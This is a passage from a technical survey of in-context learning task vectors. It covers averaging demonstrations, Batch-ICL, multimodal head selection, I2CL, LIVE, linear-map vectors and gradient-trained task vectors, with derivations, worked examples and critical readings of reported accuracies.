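For a single prompt with all *GK* demonstrations, it is about

$$\frac{b^2}{(GK)^2} + \frac{s^2}{GK}$$

Averaging the vectors from ten groups of ten demonstrations gives the same noise as a single prompt of 100. But the average keeps the bias of a ten-demonstration prompt, which is ten times as large, and adding more groups does not reduce it. This favours making the groups as large as the context window allows. However, the formula may overstate the disadvantage of averaging, because averaging also dilutes the effect of each group's dummy query, while a long prompt depends on just one.

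Another difference is that examples in one prompt can affect each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a function vector from each demonstration in a prompt by blocking the last token's attention to the other demonstrations. They fitted the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum of these vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. So the model itself roughly adds up separate contributions, which helps explain why averaging works.

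The weights in that sum depend on context. If the task is to capitalize words, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, while "plan → Plan" fits only capitalization. Wang and colleagues found that the function vector heads attend more to unambiguous examples, and that this preference gets stronger when examples can attend to earlier ones. A plain average of separate prompts cannot reweight them this way. Divide-and-conquer can reweight groups relative to each other, which might be why it overtakes the average. But random groups of ten would usually contain similar mixtures of clear and ambiguous examples, so the benefit may be small.

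### Batch-ICL

*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses one demonstration per prompt. It runs the model *N* times, each time on a different demonstration followed by the query. It then averages the *N* last-token outputs at one layer, which is chosen using 300 held-out examples. Finally, it inserts the average into a run on the query alone, and the remaining layers compute the prediction.

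Batch-ICL justifies averaging with the same gradient analogy as Li and colleagues, likening an ordinary prompt to training on one example at a time and its own method to a single step on the whole batch. Whether or not the analogy holds, the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the mean. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment, Batch-ICL beat 60% to 90% of the possible orderings of two to five demonstrations.

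Batch-ICL does not produce a reusable task vector, because every run includes the real query and the procedure must be repeated for each new one. Its accuracy rises in the middle layers and stays high through the last, whereas the vectors of Hendel and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues lose their effect in late layers. Because the query is included, the last token's state in late layers contains a prediction for that query, so averaging there is close to taking a vote over the predictions from *N* one-example prompts. Some of the gain may come from this voting rather than from a better representation of the task.

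If inputs and labels each have *T* tokens, an ordinary prompt with *N* demonstrations needs $(2N+1)^2T^2$ comparisons. Zhang and colleagues estimate about $10T^2$ for Batch-ICL, but this leaves out a factor of *N*. Batch-ICL uses *N* runs of length 3*T* and one of length *T*, which makes $(9N+1)T^2$ comparisons. For four demonstrations, Batch-ICL needs $37T^2$ comparisons and the ordinary prompt needs $81T^2$. The measured reduction in time was smaller, from 697 to 513 seconds on AG News.

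With four demonstrations, Batch-ICL was more accurate than the ordinary prompt on all five classification datasets, in both Llama 2 7B and 13B. Some of these gains mean little. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 66.9%, but always answering "yes" would score about the same because about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases.

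On AG News, Zhang and colleagues also tested 70 demonstrations totaling 5,447 tokens, more than the context window holds. The 13B model improved from 33.7% with 20 demonstrations to 39.1% with 70, while the 7B model fell from 39.4% to 33.3%. So merging can sometimes benefit from more examples than fit in the window. However, Li and colleagues got 76.0% from Llama 2 7B with only ten demonstrations in an ordinary prompt. The two papers use different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that Batch-ICL's baseline was weak.

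### Many-shot vectors for images

Images use up the context window quickly. Qwen-VL, an open model that takes images and text, has a window of 8,192 tokens and uses 256 for each image, so 32 images fill it. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) avoid this limit by running 100 prompts with four random demonstrations each. They then average each attention head's output at the last token across the prompts, so each head's mean draws on 400 demonstrations.

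They then search for the heads where these means should replace the model's own outputs, using 100 other labelled examples. Each head has a probability of selection. The search samples a set of heads, inserts their means, and measures the loss on the correct answer. It then raises the probabilities of heads in sets that gave a low loss, using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The labels therefore affect the choice of heads, but not the vectors inserted there.

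Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, argue that averaging so many demonstrations into one fixed vector loses details of the task. They pick the heads whose outputs change most when demonstrations are present. For each head, they group the outputs from many prompts into 16 clusters and use REINFORCE to choose which cluster's centre to insert. Both papers tested Qwen-VL on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photos:

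| Method | Examples used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0 | 35.2 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 8 | 44.3 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 16 | 46.9 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 32 | 49.8 |
| Mean outputs, searched heads (Huang and colleagues) | 500 | 45.6 |
| Chosen cluster centres (Ma and colleagues) | 400 | 58.3 |

Huang and colleagues compared their method with prompts of up to eight demonstrations, and it did better. Ma and colleagues added longer prompts and found that 16 demonstrations in the prompt did better than the averages over hundreds. The averages did much better in some other models, such as VILA-1.5-8B, where they scored 55.2% on VizWiz, compared with 44.2% for eight demonstrations in the prompt.

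The choice of heads strongly affects accuracy. Function vectors, which use heads chosen by causal effect, raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on VizWiz only to 36.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute 14.0 points of their gain over using no demonstrations to their choice of heads and another 9.1 to clustering. The gain from clustering may only partly reflect information lost in averaging, since choosing among 16 centres also gives the labels more influence over the result. On four other datasets, their method beat the averaged vectors in Qwen-VL by only one to four points.

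### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when every group's vector represents the same task plus independent noise. If the noise is correlated, for example because every prompt has the same unusual format, averaging can't remove all of it, no matter how many groups are added.

Averaging can hurt performance when the vectors encode different sub-tasks. If half the groups contain translations into French and half into Spanish, the mean lies between two useful vectors and may not produce either language reliably. Mixing the examples before grouping them makes the groups more alike, but each vector then has to represent both sub-tasks. VizWiz questions vary widely, so the dataset may have this problem, and that would fit the large gain from clustering there.

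A different problem arises when no single demonstration reveals the rule. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, asked LLaMA 7B to label strings 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 78% with demonstrations, 57% with an individual task vector and 61% with a vector averaged over the whole dataset. Averaging recovered only 4 of the 21 missing points, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. Averaging helped more on an easier rule, whether a digit is at least 5, raising accuracy from 55% to 62%, close to the 64% from demonstrations.

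### Longer context windows

Longer context windows have removed much of the original reason for aggregation. Ma and colleagues cite work that puts more than 1,000 text demonstrations in a prompt, and a benchmark that gives GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 2,000 multimodal ones, with substantial gains. Huang and colleagues also point out that users of such proprietary models cannot inject a vector, because doing so requires access to the activations.

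Replacing demonstrations with a vector saves computation, but less than a comparison with a freshly processed prompt suggests, because a server can process the demonstrations once, store their keys and values, and reuse them for every query. The vector still takes far less memory than this cache, and new queries don't have to attend to the stored tokens. In Llama 2 7B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 4,000-token prompt, while a state vector covering 14 layers takes about 115 kilobytes.

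Some methods fall between a full cache and one vector. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that compresses the demonstrations separately at each layer. On classification tasks with many labels, it typically loses less than 10% accuracy at eightfold compression, while other prompt-compression methods can lose over 70%.

For images, the context window can still be a constraint. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) gives both speed and context length as reasons to replace a block of demonstrations with a vector. Its method measures how the block shifts the hidden state at several layers, averages those shifts, and adds the result at the same layers for later queries. The method is meant to save time and context space in models that can already use the demonstrations, not to improve accuracy.

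## Fitting a vector to the model's own in-context behaviour

Averaging and momentum combine activations using the same weights for every task. Another option is to learn those weights, or the vector itself, by minimising a loss. The four methods below do this while still relying on the model's behaviour when it is given demonstrations. Two learn how to mix activations taken from demonstrations, and the other two train the model to behave without demonstrations as it does with them.

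### Learning a weight for every attention head

Saglam and colleagues learn one weight for each attention head's mean output, and add each layer's weighted sum to the hidden state at that layer. They compute the mean outputs from ordinary prompts but train the weights on prompts with shuffled answers, like those Todd and colleagues used to search for heads. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer to the query. Because shuffled demonstrations contain little information about the task, most of the improvement has to come from the weights.

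Fitting 448 numbers in GPT-J this way takes a lot of data and compute. Each language task used 10,000 labelled samples and about 120,000 training steps on batches of 256 prompts, or roughly 30 million prompts in all. After training, only the final sums need to be stored, which amount to 28 vectors, or 114,688 numbers.

The learned weights averaged 41.2% on 15 tasks with only the query in the prompt, compared with 26.3% for Hendel and colleagues' extracted vector, 25.2% for the averaged state vector and 24.5% for function vectors. In-context vectors, which also act at every layer, came second with 31.1%, so this may explain part of the advantage.

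When the test prompt contained five demonstrations with shuffled answers, adding the vector raised accuracy from 42.5% to 65.6%. On sentiment analysis, accuracy rose from 10.9% to 94.5%. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the permitted answers, and the weights were trained only on prompts of this kind. The main comparison has no figures for intact demonstrations, so it doesn't show how close the method comes to ordinary in-context learning.

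Saglam and colleagues also tested prompts longer than any the model had seen in training. They used GPT-2 models with 9.5 million parameters, which Garg and colleagues had pretrained on regression. Each prompt lists points *x* with their values *f*(*x*) for some random function *f*, and the model predicts the value at a new point. For linear functions, the pretraining prompts had at most 41 points, so the model's representations of later positions were untrained and its error rose on longer prompts. Fitting 96 head weights on prompts of 56 points kept the error low up to 101 points. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions, while in-context vectors increased the error.

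Saglam and colleagues take this as evidence that their vector encodes the task. But the demonstrations are still in the prompt, and all functions of a class share the same 96 weights, so the weights can't contain any particular function. The vector may only counteract the untrained positions, so that the model can process the points as usual. Saglam and colleagues also tried LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank change to the weight matrices, but it brought no notable improvement with about 196,000 parameters. They conclude that the gain does not come from fine-tuning alone, but one unsuccessful LoRA setup is weak evidence for that.

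They also compared the final hidden states on 101-point prompts with those on prompts of the familiar length. For linear functions, the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) was 1.10 with no vector, 0.65 with a function vector and 0.30 with head weights trained at the full length. The loss measured only the error in the answer, yet training also moved the hidden states closer to those on prompts of the familiar length.

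### Calibrating coefficients on the demonstrations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, fit a similarly small set of coefficients with far less data. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who introduced state vectors.) Their method, I2CL, works as follows:

1. Run the model on each demonstration separately. At every layer, save what the attention heads and the feedforward network write into the last token.
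2. Average these outputs over the demonstrations. This gives two vectors per layer, $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$.
3. Run the model on a new query, and at every layer and every token mix the averages with the model's own outputs $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\, \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\, \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell)$$

Setting every λ to 0 and every β to 1 gives the ordinary model. Calibration starts from λ = 0.1 and β = 1 and adjusts the four numbers in each layer by gradient descent. Llama 2 7B has 128 of these numbers. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct labels on the same demonstrations that produced the averages, so the method needs no further examples. It takes one or two minutes on an A100 GPU. The stored averages contain 262,144 numbers.

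Overfitting is a risk with so few examples, so Li, Xu and colleagues add a little random noise to the hidden states during calibration. This raised mean accuracy from 72.2% to 75.1%, but ten times as much noise reduced it to 40.5%.

On nine classification datasets, mostly with five demonstrations per class, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% without demonstrations, 66.2% with Hendel and colleagues' vector, 75.1% with I2CL and 76.4% with the demonstrations in the prompt. The gap between I2CL and in-context learning is this small because of one dataset, Subj, where the model labels sentences as subjective or objective. On Subj, in-context learning scored 52.6%, barely above chance, and I2CL scored 73.8%. Over the other eight datasets, in-context learning averaged 79.3% and I2CL averaged 75.3%.

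The result on Subj makes sense if I2CL learns during calibration which inputs get which labels, and the ablations support this. Pairing inputs with random labels when computing the averages made little difference, while random labels during calibration made the method fail. The averages still matter, since calibrating coefficients for random vectors instead gave only 34.6% accuracy. So the activations seem to supply useful directions, and the calibration labels determine how far to move along each one, sometimes backwards. When Li, Xu and colleagues allowed only positive additions and left the model's own outputs unscaled, accuracy fell to 63.6%.

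The coefficients also work with averages from new demonstrations, so each task needs only one calibration. I2CL is less sensitive than in-context learning to the choice of demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues drew 20 sets and took the one that worked worst in a prompt. With that set, in-context learning lost about 7 points and I2CL about half a point.

### Training free vectors to imitate demonstrations

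Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, train new vectors instead of mixing saved ones. Their target is still the model's in-context behaviour, and they motivate the method with an exact identity. Suppose a token in the query attends to both the demonstrations *D* and the query *Q*. Let $Z_D$ and $Z_Q$ be the sums of its exponentiated attention scores over each part. The output of an attention head is then

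$$a = \mu\, a_D + (1-\mu)\, a_Q, \qquad \mu = \frac{Z_D}{Z_D + Z_Q}$$

where $a_D$ is what the head would write if it could attend only to the demonstrations, and $a_Q$ is what it would write if it could attend only to the query. This keeps the softmax, unlike the gradient-descent analogy. Subtracting $a_Q$ shows that the demonstrations shift the head's output by $\mu(a_D - a_Q)$. The shift depends on the query, so a fixed vector can only approximate it.

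Peng and colleagues use one trainable vector per layer, multiplied by a trainable weight, and add it to the hidden state of every query token. In IDEFICS-9B, an open model that takes images and text, this makes 131,104 parameters. The training data are 8,000 labelled questions about images. For each question, the model makes one prediction with 32 random demonstrations in the prompt and another with only the vectors. The loss is

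$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{icl}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{vec}}) - \lambda \log P_{\mathrm{vec}}(y)$$

The first term compares the two predictions, and the second is the usual loss on the correct answer *y*. Every question gets a new sample of demonstrations, so the vectors have to capture what the samples share.

They tested the method on VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about images, and on OKVQA, where the questions also require outside knowledge:

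| Method | VQAv2 (%) | OKVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Extracted task vector | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Trained on in-context predictions only | 54.8 | 46.9 |
| 32 demonstrations in the prompt | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| Trained on both | 58.5 | 50.1 |

Vectors trained only to imitate the model's in-context predictions score within about 1.5 points of using the demonstrations themselves, and vectors do better than the demonstrations only when the loss also includes correct answers. Imitation may beat training on labels so clearly because a prediction gives a probability for every possible answer, and so carries more information than a label. However, on VQAv2 the label-trained vectors scored below an extracted vector that involved no gradient descent, so poor training settings may also explain part of the gap.

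The vectors can do better than a prompt with many more demonstrations than they were trained with. When each training question came with one demonstration, they scored 56.8% on VQAv2, compared with 51.4% for one demonstration in the prompt and 56.2% for 32. Including the correct answers in the loss probably explains some of the improvement. Training on thousands of different demonstrations would also help, since the errors that any one of them causes tend to average out.

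Peng and colleagues also checked whether the vectors move the model's hidden state in the same direction as demonstrations do. At the first token of the answer, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.74 on VQAv2 and 0.83 on OKVQA, compared with 0.49 and 0.33 for the extracted vector. The KL term makes some agreement likely but doesn't guarantee it, because it compares only predictions, and quite different hidden states can produce the same prediction.

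LoRA, trained on the same number of samples with nearly nine times as many parameters, reached only 49.0% and 34.2%. But Peng and colleagues applied it only to the model's output head, so these scores are weak evidence of how LoRA performs in its usual form. Running the model with the vectors took about a 25th of the arithmetic needed with a 32-demonstration prompt and was about eight times as fast.

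### Distance from in-context predictions as a measure of quality

Kwon and colleagues propose the same KL divergence as a way to judge any task vector. For an extraction method *f* and a set of demonstrations *Z*, they define

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big)\Big]$$

NTP stands for next-token probability, and the expectation is an average over queries *x*. $P_{\mathrm{icl}}$ is the prediction with *Z* in the prompt, and $P_{\mathrm{tv}}$ is the prediction with the vector in place of *Z*. Both include only the probabilities of the task's labels, rescaled to sum to one.

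For example, suppose the model has to label a film review. With demonstrations it gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and with the vector it gives 0.6. The divergence for this review is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

The divergence would be zero if the vector also gave 0.9. The calculation does not use the true label, so the divergence can be computed on unlabelled queries. But if the review is negative, a vector that moves the model's output from 0.6 towards 0.9 lowers the divergence while making the prediction worse.

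Kwon and colleagues measured divergence and accuracy for extracted task vectors, function vectors, state vectors and I2CL. They used two models, four datasets and 20 random draws of demonstrations. Lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy in every case, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6.

These correlations give only limited support for the metric. Each one compares different demonstrations within one method, so it does not directly show that the metric ranks methods correctly. In-context learning also scored between 85% and 98% on these datasets, so matching the model's in-context answers was almost the same as answering correctly.

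### Predicting the effect of demonstrations with a linear map

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to make the metric small. Let $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ be the last token's final-layer state when the prompt contains only the query (zs stands for zero-shot), and $h_{\mathrm{icl}}$ the same state with demonstrations. Adding $h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ would reproduce the in-context prediction exactly, but computing it for a new query requires the demonstrations. So they predict it from $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ with a matrix *W*:

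$$v = W h_{\mathrm{zs}}, \qquad h_{\mathrm{tv}} = h_{\mathrm{zs}} + v$$

No formula gives the *W* that minimizes the KL divergence. Kwon and colleagues minimize the squared distance between $h_{\mathrm{tv}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{icl}}$ instead, and justify the substitution with a bound:

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{tv}}\|^2}$$

Here $C_1$ limits how much the unembedding can stretch a difference between hidden states, and $C_2$ limits how much the log-softmax can stretch a difference between scores. Nearby states therefore produce similar predictions. The converse doesn't hold, because states can differ greatly in directions that don't affect the label scores.

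To fit the matrix, they run the model on *N* = 256 unlabelled queries, once with the demonstrations and once without. The columns of a matrix *H* are the states $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$, and the columns of *Y* are the differences $h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{zs}}$. Ridge regression minimizes

$$\|Y - WH\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives $(Y - WH)H^\top = \lambda W$, and solving for *W* gives

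$$W = Y H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

In a model with *d* = 4,096, each row of *W* has 4,096 unknowns but only 256 equations, so infinitely many matrices would fit about equally well without the penalty. Kwon and colleagues use λ = 5, though λ = 1 and λ = 10 gave almost the same accuracy.

They now store a matrix, *W*, instead of a compact vector. At *d* = 4,096, its 16.8 million entries take 34 megabytes at 16-bit precision, as much memory as the cached keys and values of a 64-token prompt in Llama 2 7B. The formula gives *W* a rank of at most 256, so one could compress it without loss into two factors, but these would still hold 2.1 million numbers. The matrix makes the vector depend on the query, and a single fixed vector in the same place did far worse.

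Earlier task vectors change what later layers compute, whereas here only the unembedding follows the injection. If $U_C$ contains the rows of the unembedding for the task's labels, the label scores are $U_C(I + W)h_{\mathrm{zs}}$, a linear function of the original state. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, which is the dot product of $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ with a single 4,096-dimensional vector. So on a two-label task, the method is equivalent to a linear classifier trained to imitate in-context learning. Its success shows that the final state already contains much of the information needed to classify the input, but provides little evidence about how the model represents the task.

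### Older methods on newer models

Kwon and colleagues compared the linear map with the earlier methods on eight classification datasets and five models, using 30 demonstrations. They report these mean accuracies in percent:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.2 | 69.7 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
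| Function vector | 58.9 | 71.3 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 63.7 |
| I2CL, default coefficients | 62.9 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| Extracted task vector | 68.9 | 75.5 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Averaged state vector | 69.8 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| I2CL, calibrated | 68.8 | 72.1 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| Linear map | 77.6 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 84.7 | 85.8 | 75.9 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

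(The published task scores for calibrated I2CL in Qwen 3 8B average 74.0, not 72.1.)

The paper's headline claim is that the linear map improves average accuracy by 9.2%. This is its lead in percentage points over the state vector in Llama 2 13B, where that lead is largest. Across all five models, the linear map beats the best of the four methods in the main comparison by an average of 5.7 points. That comparison excludes training by gradient descent, so it uses I2CL's default coefficients. Calibrating them raises I2CL's accuracy by nearly ten points, and it then beats the linear map in both Llama 2 models.

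The state vector scores less than a point higher than the extracted vector on average. In the original state vector paper, averaging added ten points on mostly single-word tasks, but that gain evidently doesn't carry over to classifying sentences. Function vectors may score low partly because Kwon and colleagues used only ten heads in every model, fewer than Todd and colleagues chose for Llama 2.

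The linear map uses more examples than competing methods, which use 32 labelled ones to choose a layer or a depth. When every method could use the same 256 queries in Llama 3.1 8B, the extracted vector's accuracy rose to 72.3% and the state vector's to 72.6%, still below the map's 75.5%. Fitting the map takes 43 seconds, and afterwards the model answers a query about ten times as fast as it does with demonstrations in the prompt. Replacing the map with a 16-layer network raised accuracy to 79.4% but took about 5.5 times as long to fit.

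The method works less well on tasks with longer outputs. Kwon and colleagues tested it on translation, summarization and grade-school maths problems in Llama 3.1 8B. The basic version, which changes only the first output token, raised the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation) from 28.4 to 30.5, while demonstrations reached 35.7. On the maths problems, it lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 20.4%. Fitting and applying the map at every output token raised maths accuracy to 28.6%, still well below the 49.7% from demonstrations.

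### When the demonstrations teach the model little

Matching in-context behaviour reduces the need for labels. Kwon and colleagues need labels for the 30 demonstrations but not for the 256 queries, so the method suits tasks where text is plentiful and labelling it is expensive. (Peng and colleagues could train this way too if they dropped the second term of their loss, at a cost of three to four points.)

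The disadvantage is that the model's in-context predictions become the target, even when they are poor. Llama 2 7B again learns almost nothing from demonstrations on Subj. It scored 54.5% with them and 50.3% with the linear map, which is fitted to reproduce their effect. Calibrated I2CL, which trains on the labels, scored 81.6%. Fitting the map more accurately wouldn't close this gap, because the target predictions are close to chance.

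One way around this is to imitate a better model. Kwon and colleagues fitted a map that moves the predictions of Qwen 2.5 7B towards those that the 72B version makes from ten demonstrations. The two models have hidden states of different sizes but share a vocabulary, so the map corrects the scores for each token instead of the hidden state. The small model's accuracy rose to 80.0%, from 73.6% with a map fitted to its own in-context predictions. This is about the same as the 80.6% it gets with ten demonstrations in its prompt. On Subj, where the large model is much better at learning from demonstrations, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 90.2%. On TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for, the large model does worse from demonstrations than the small one (75.4% against 87.0%), and imitating it reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

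## Training a task vector by gradient descent on labelled examples

Calibrated I2CL did well on Subj because it learned from labels, but it could only rescale activations the model had already produced. Yang, Cho and colleagues instead learn every number in the vector by gradient descent, without using saved activations. In the basic version, the prompt contains no demonstrations during training or afterwards.

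Training task vectors by gradient descent comes from work on steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters optimized vectors that made a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence. Cao and colleagues (2024) trained steering vectors on human preferences between responses, and Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained them on a single example. Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) apply the same approach to tasks where the right output is different for every input.

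### The loss and its gradient

For a query $x_q$ with correct label $y_q$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(y_q \mid x_q, \theta, \mathbb{L}, \mathbb{P})$$

Here $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathbb{P}$ is the set of token positions where the method adds a vector. Each combination of layer and position gets its own vector, so two layers and five positions would need ten vectors. In the simplest case, the method adds one vector to the last token's hidden state at one layer. If a label has several tokens, the loss averages their log probabilities.

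The model's weights stay fixed, but the gradient still has to pass through them to reach θ. Let *F* stand for everything the model does to the last token's state between layer ℓ and the unembedding *U*. The scores are then $z = U F(h_\ell + \theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = J^\top U^\top (p - e_y)$$

where *p* contains the predicted probability of every token, $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *F*. From right to left, $p - e_y$ is the error in the prediction. Multiplying by $U^\top$ turns it into a direction in the final hidden state, and multiplying by $J^\top$ converts that into a direction at layer ℓ.

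The frozen weights determine *J* and *U*, but the optimizer changes only θ. The backward pass can stop at layer ℓ because nothing below it depends on θ. It produces a real gradient, unlike the differences between state vectors that Li and colleagues fed to their optimizers. The gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, and the backward pass computes a new one after every step.

### One gradient step by hand

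In a small example, the model's hidden states have two numbers and its only outputs are "positive" and "negative". A single frozen layer follows the injection and swaps the two numbers. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for "positive" and the second as the score for "negative". A favourable film review produces the state (2, 1) at the injection layer, and the task vector θ starts at (0, 0).

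1. The frozen layer turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31.
2. The error is $p - e_y = (0.27 - 1,\ 0.73 - 0) = (-0.73,\ 0.73)$.
3. Passing the error back through the frozen layer swaps its entries, so the gradient for θ is (0.73, −0.73).
4. A step with learning rate 1 sets θ to (−0.73, 0.73).
5. The state is now (1.27, 1.73) and the scores are (1.73, 1.27). The probability of "positive" is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49.

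The step increased the second number even though the unembedding takes the score for "positive" from the first. The gradient accounted for the swap.

But θ has to work for every query. Suppose the batch also contains an unfavourable review with the state (2, 0), which the model already labels correctly with a probability of 0.88. Its gradient is (−0.12, 0.12), which is a sixth as large as the first review's and points the opposite way. Averaging the two gradients and taking one step from zero sets θ to (−0.31, 0.31). The probability of the correct label rises from 0.27 to 0.40 for the first review and falls from 0.88 to 0.80 for the second. The mean loss falls from 0.72 to 0.56.

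Everything after the injection is linear in this example, so θ shifts the scores of both reviews by the same amount. In a transformer, the later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can affect different queries differently.

### The training recipe

Yang and colleagues use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Each epoch uses 100 examples drawn at random from the training split, or the whole split if it is smaller. They train for up to ten epochs, stopping early if validation accuracy doesn't improve for two epochs in a row, and keep the vector with the best validation accuracy.

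These settings limit how far the vector can move. Because Adam scales out the size of the gradient, its first step changes every number in θ by about 0.001. Even with a separate step for each example, ten epochs would make only 1,000 steps, and a number could change by only about 1 in total. (Weight decay would shrink the vector by about 1% over that time, so it hardly matters.)

A change of 1 can be large or small, depending on the size of the activations. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*, a 2026 paper on speech recognition, trained steering vectors from zero and needed a learning rate of 0.05 for HuBERT but only 0.001 for wav2vec 2.0. The paper explains that models with larger activations need a higher rate for steering to have any effect. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats a steering vector as a strength multiplied by a direction and uses a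 separate learning rate for each. Yang and colleagues use the same learning rate at every layer, although they note in an appendix that the scale of hidden states varies strongly between layers. Some of the differences they find between layers may therefore come from the step size.

For each dataset, they take as many labelled training examples as there are test examples and split them into training and validation sets. Antonym has 400 test examples, so they use 240 pairs to fit the vector and 160 to decide when to stop training. Capital has only 97 test examples, so the same 60:40 split would leave about 58 countries for training. A vector of 4,096 numbers can generalize from so few examples because the capitals are already stored in the model and the vector only has to trigger their retrieval.

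### Accuracy on seven datasets

Three of the seven datasets come from Todd and colleagues. Their tasks are naming a country's capital, capitalizing a word's first letter, and giving an antonym. The other four are classification datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), TREC (question type), and SNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). The main model is Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which has 32 layers.

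Yang and colleagues first added the vector at the last token, testing one layer at a time. On average across the datasets, the trained vector beat the extracted vector and the function vector at every layer. In early layers, it matched or exceeded in-context learning with eight demonstrations. Its accuracy declined with depth but remained well above zero in the last layers, where the other two vectors had almost no effect.

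They take this as evidence that the model can use a task vector no matter how late it enters. Whether that is right depends on what counts as using it. If θ enters after the last layer, only a normalization and the unembedding follow, so it raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens for every query. That can make the model answer with one of the permitted labels, but no layers remain to carry out the task.

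They then fixed the layer at 16 and varied the setup. All accuracies are averages over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Where the vectors go | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
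| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

The trained vector scored more than twice as high as the extracted vectors, and higher than in-context learning with eight demonstrations, which scored just under 80%.

The extracted vectors look weaker here than in other work. Yang and colleagues put every vector at the middle layer, whereas Hendel and colleagues choose a layer for each task and Todd and colleagues inject about a third of the way up. Yang and colleagues also build function vectors from 100 heads, while Todd and colleagues used 20 for a model of similar size. When Kwon and colleagues chose the layer on labelled examples, the extracted vector came within 12 points of demonstrations in the same model. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports results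 with the layer chosen for each task. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, the extracted vector averaged 75.8% across five models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, and five demonstrations averaged 86.8%. The tasks differ, but both results suggest that a well-chosen layer would close much of the 46-point gap. The layer sweep only partly tests this, because it averages over all datasets at each layer instead of picking the best layer for each one.

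### How much of the gain is answer format

Without a vector or demonstrations, the models in these experiments are almost always wrong. Llama 3 70B averages 2.5% across the seven datasets. Even if all its correct answers came from SST-2, it would score less than 18% on that dataset, where guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. So the model must usually output something other than a label.

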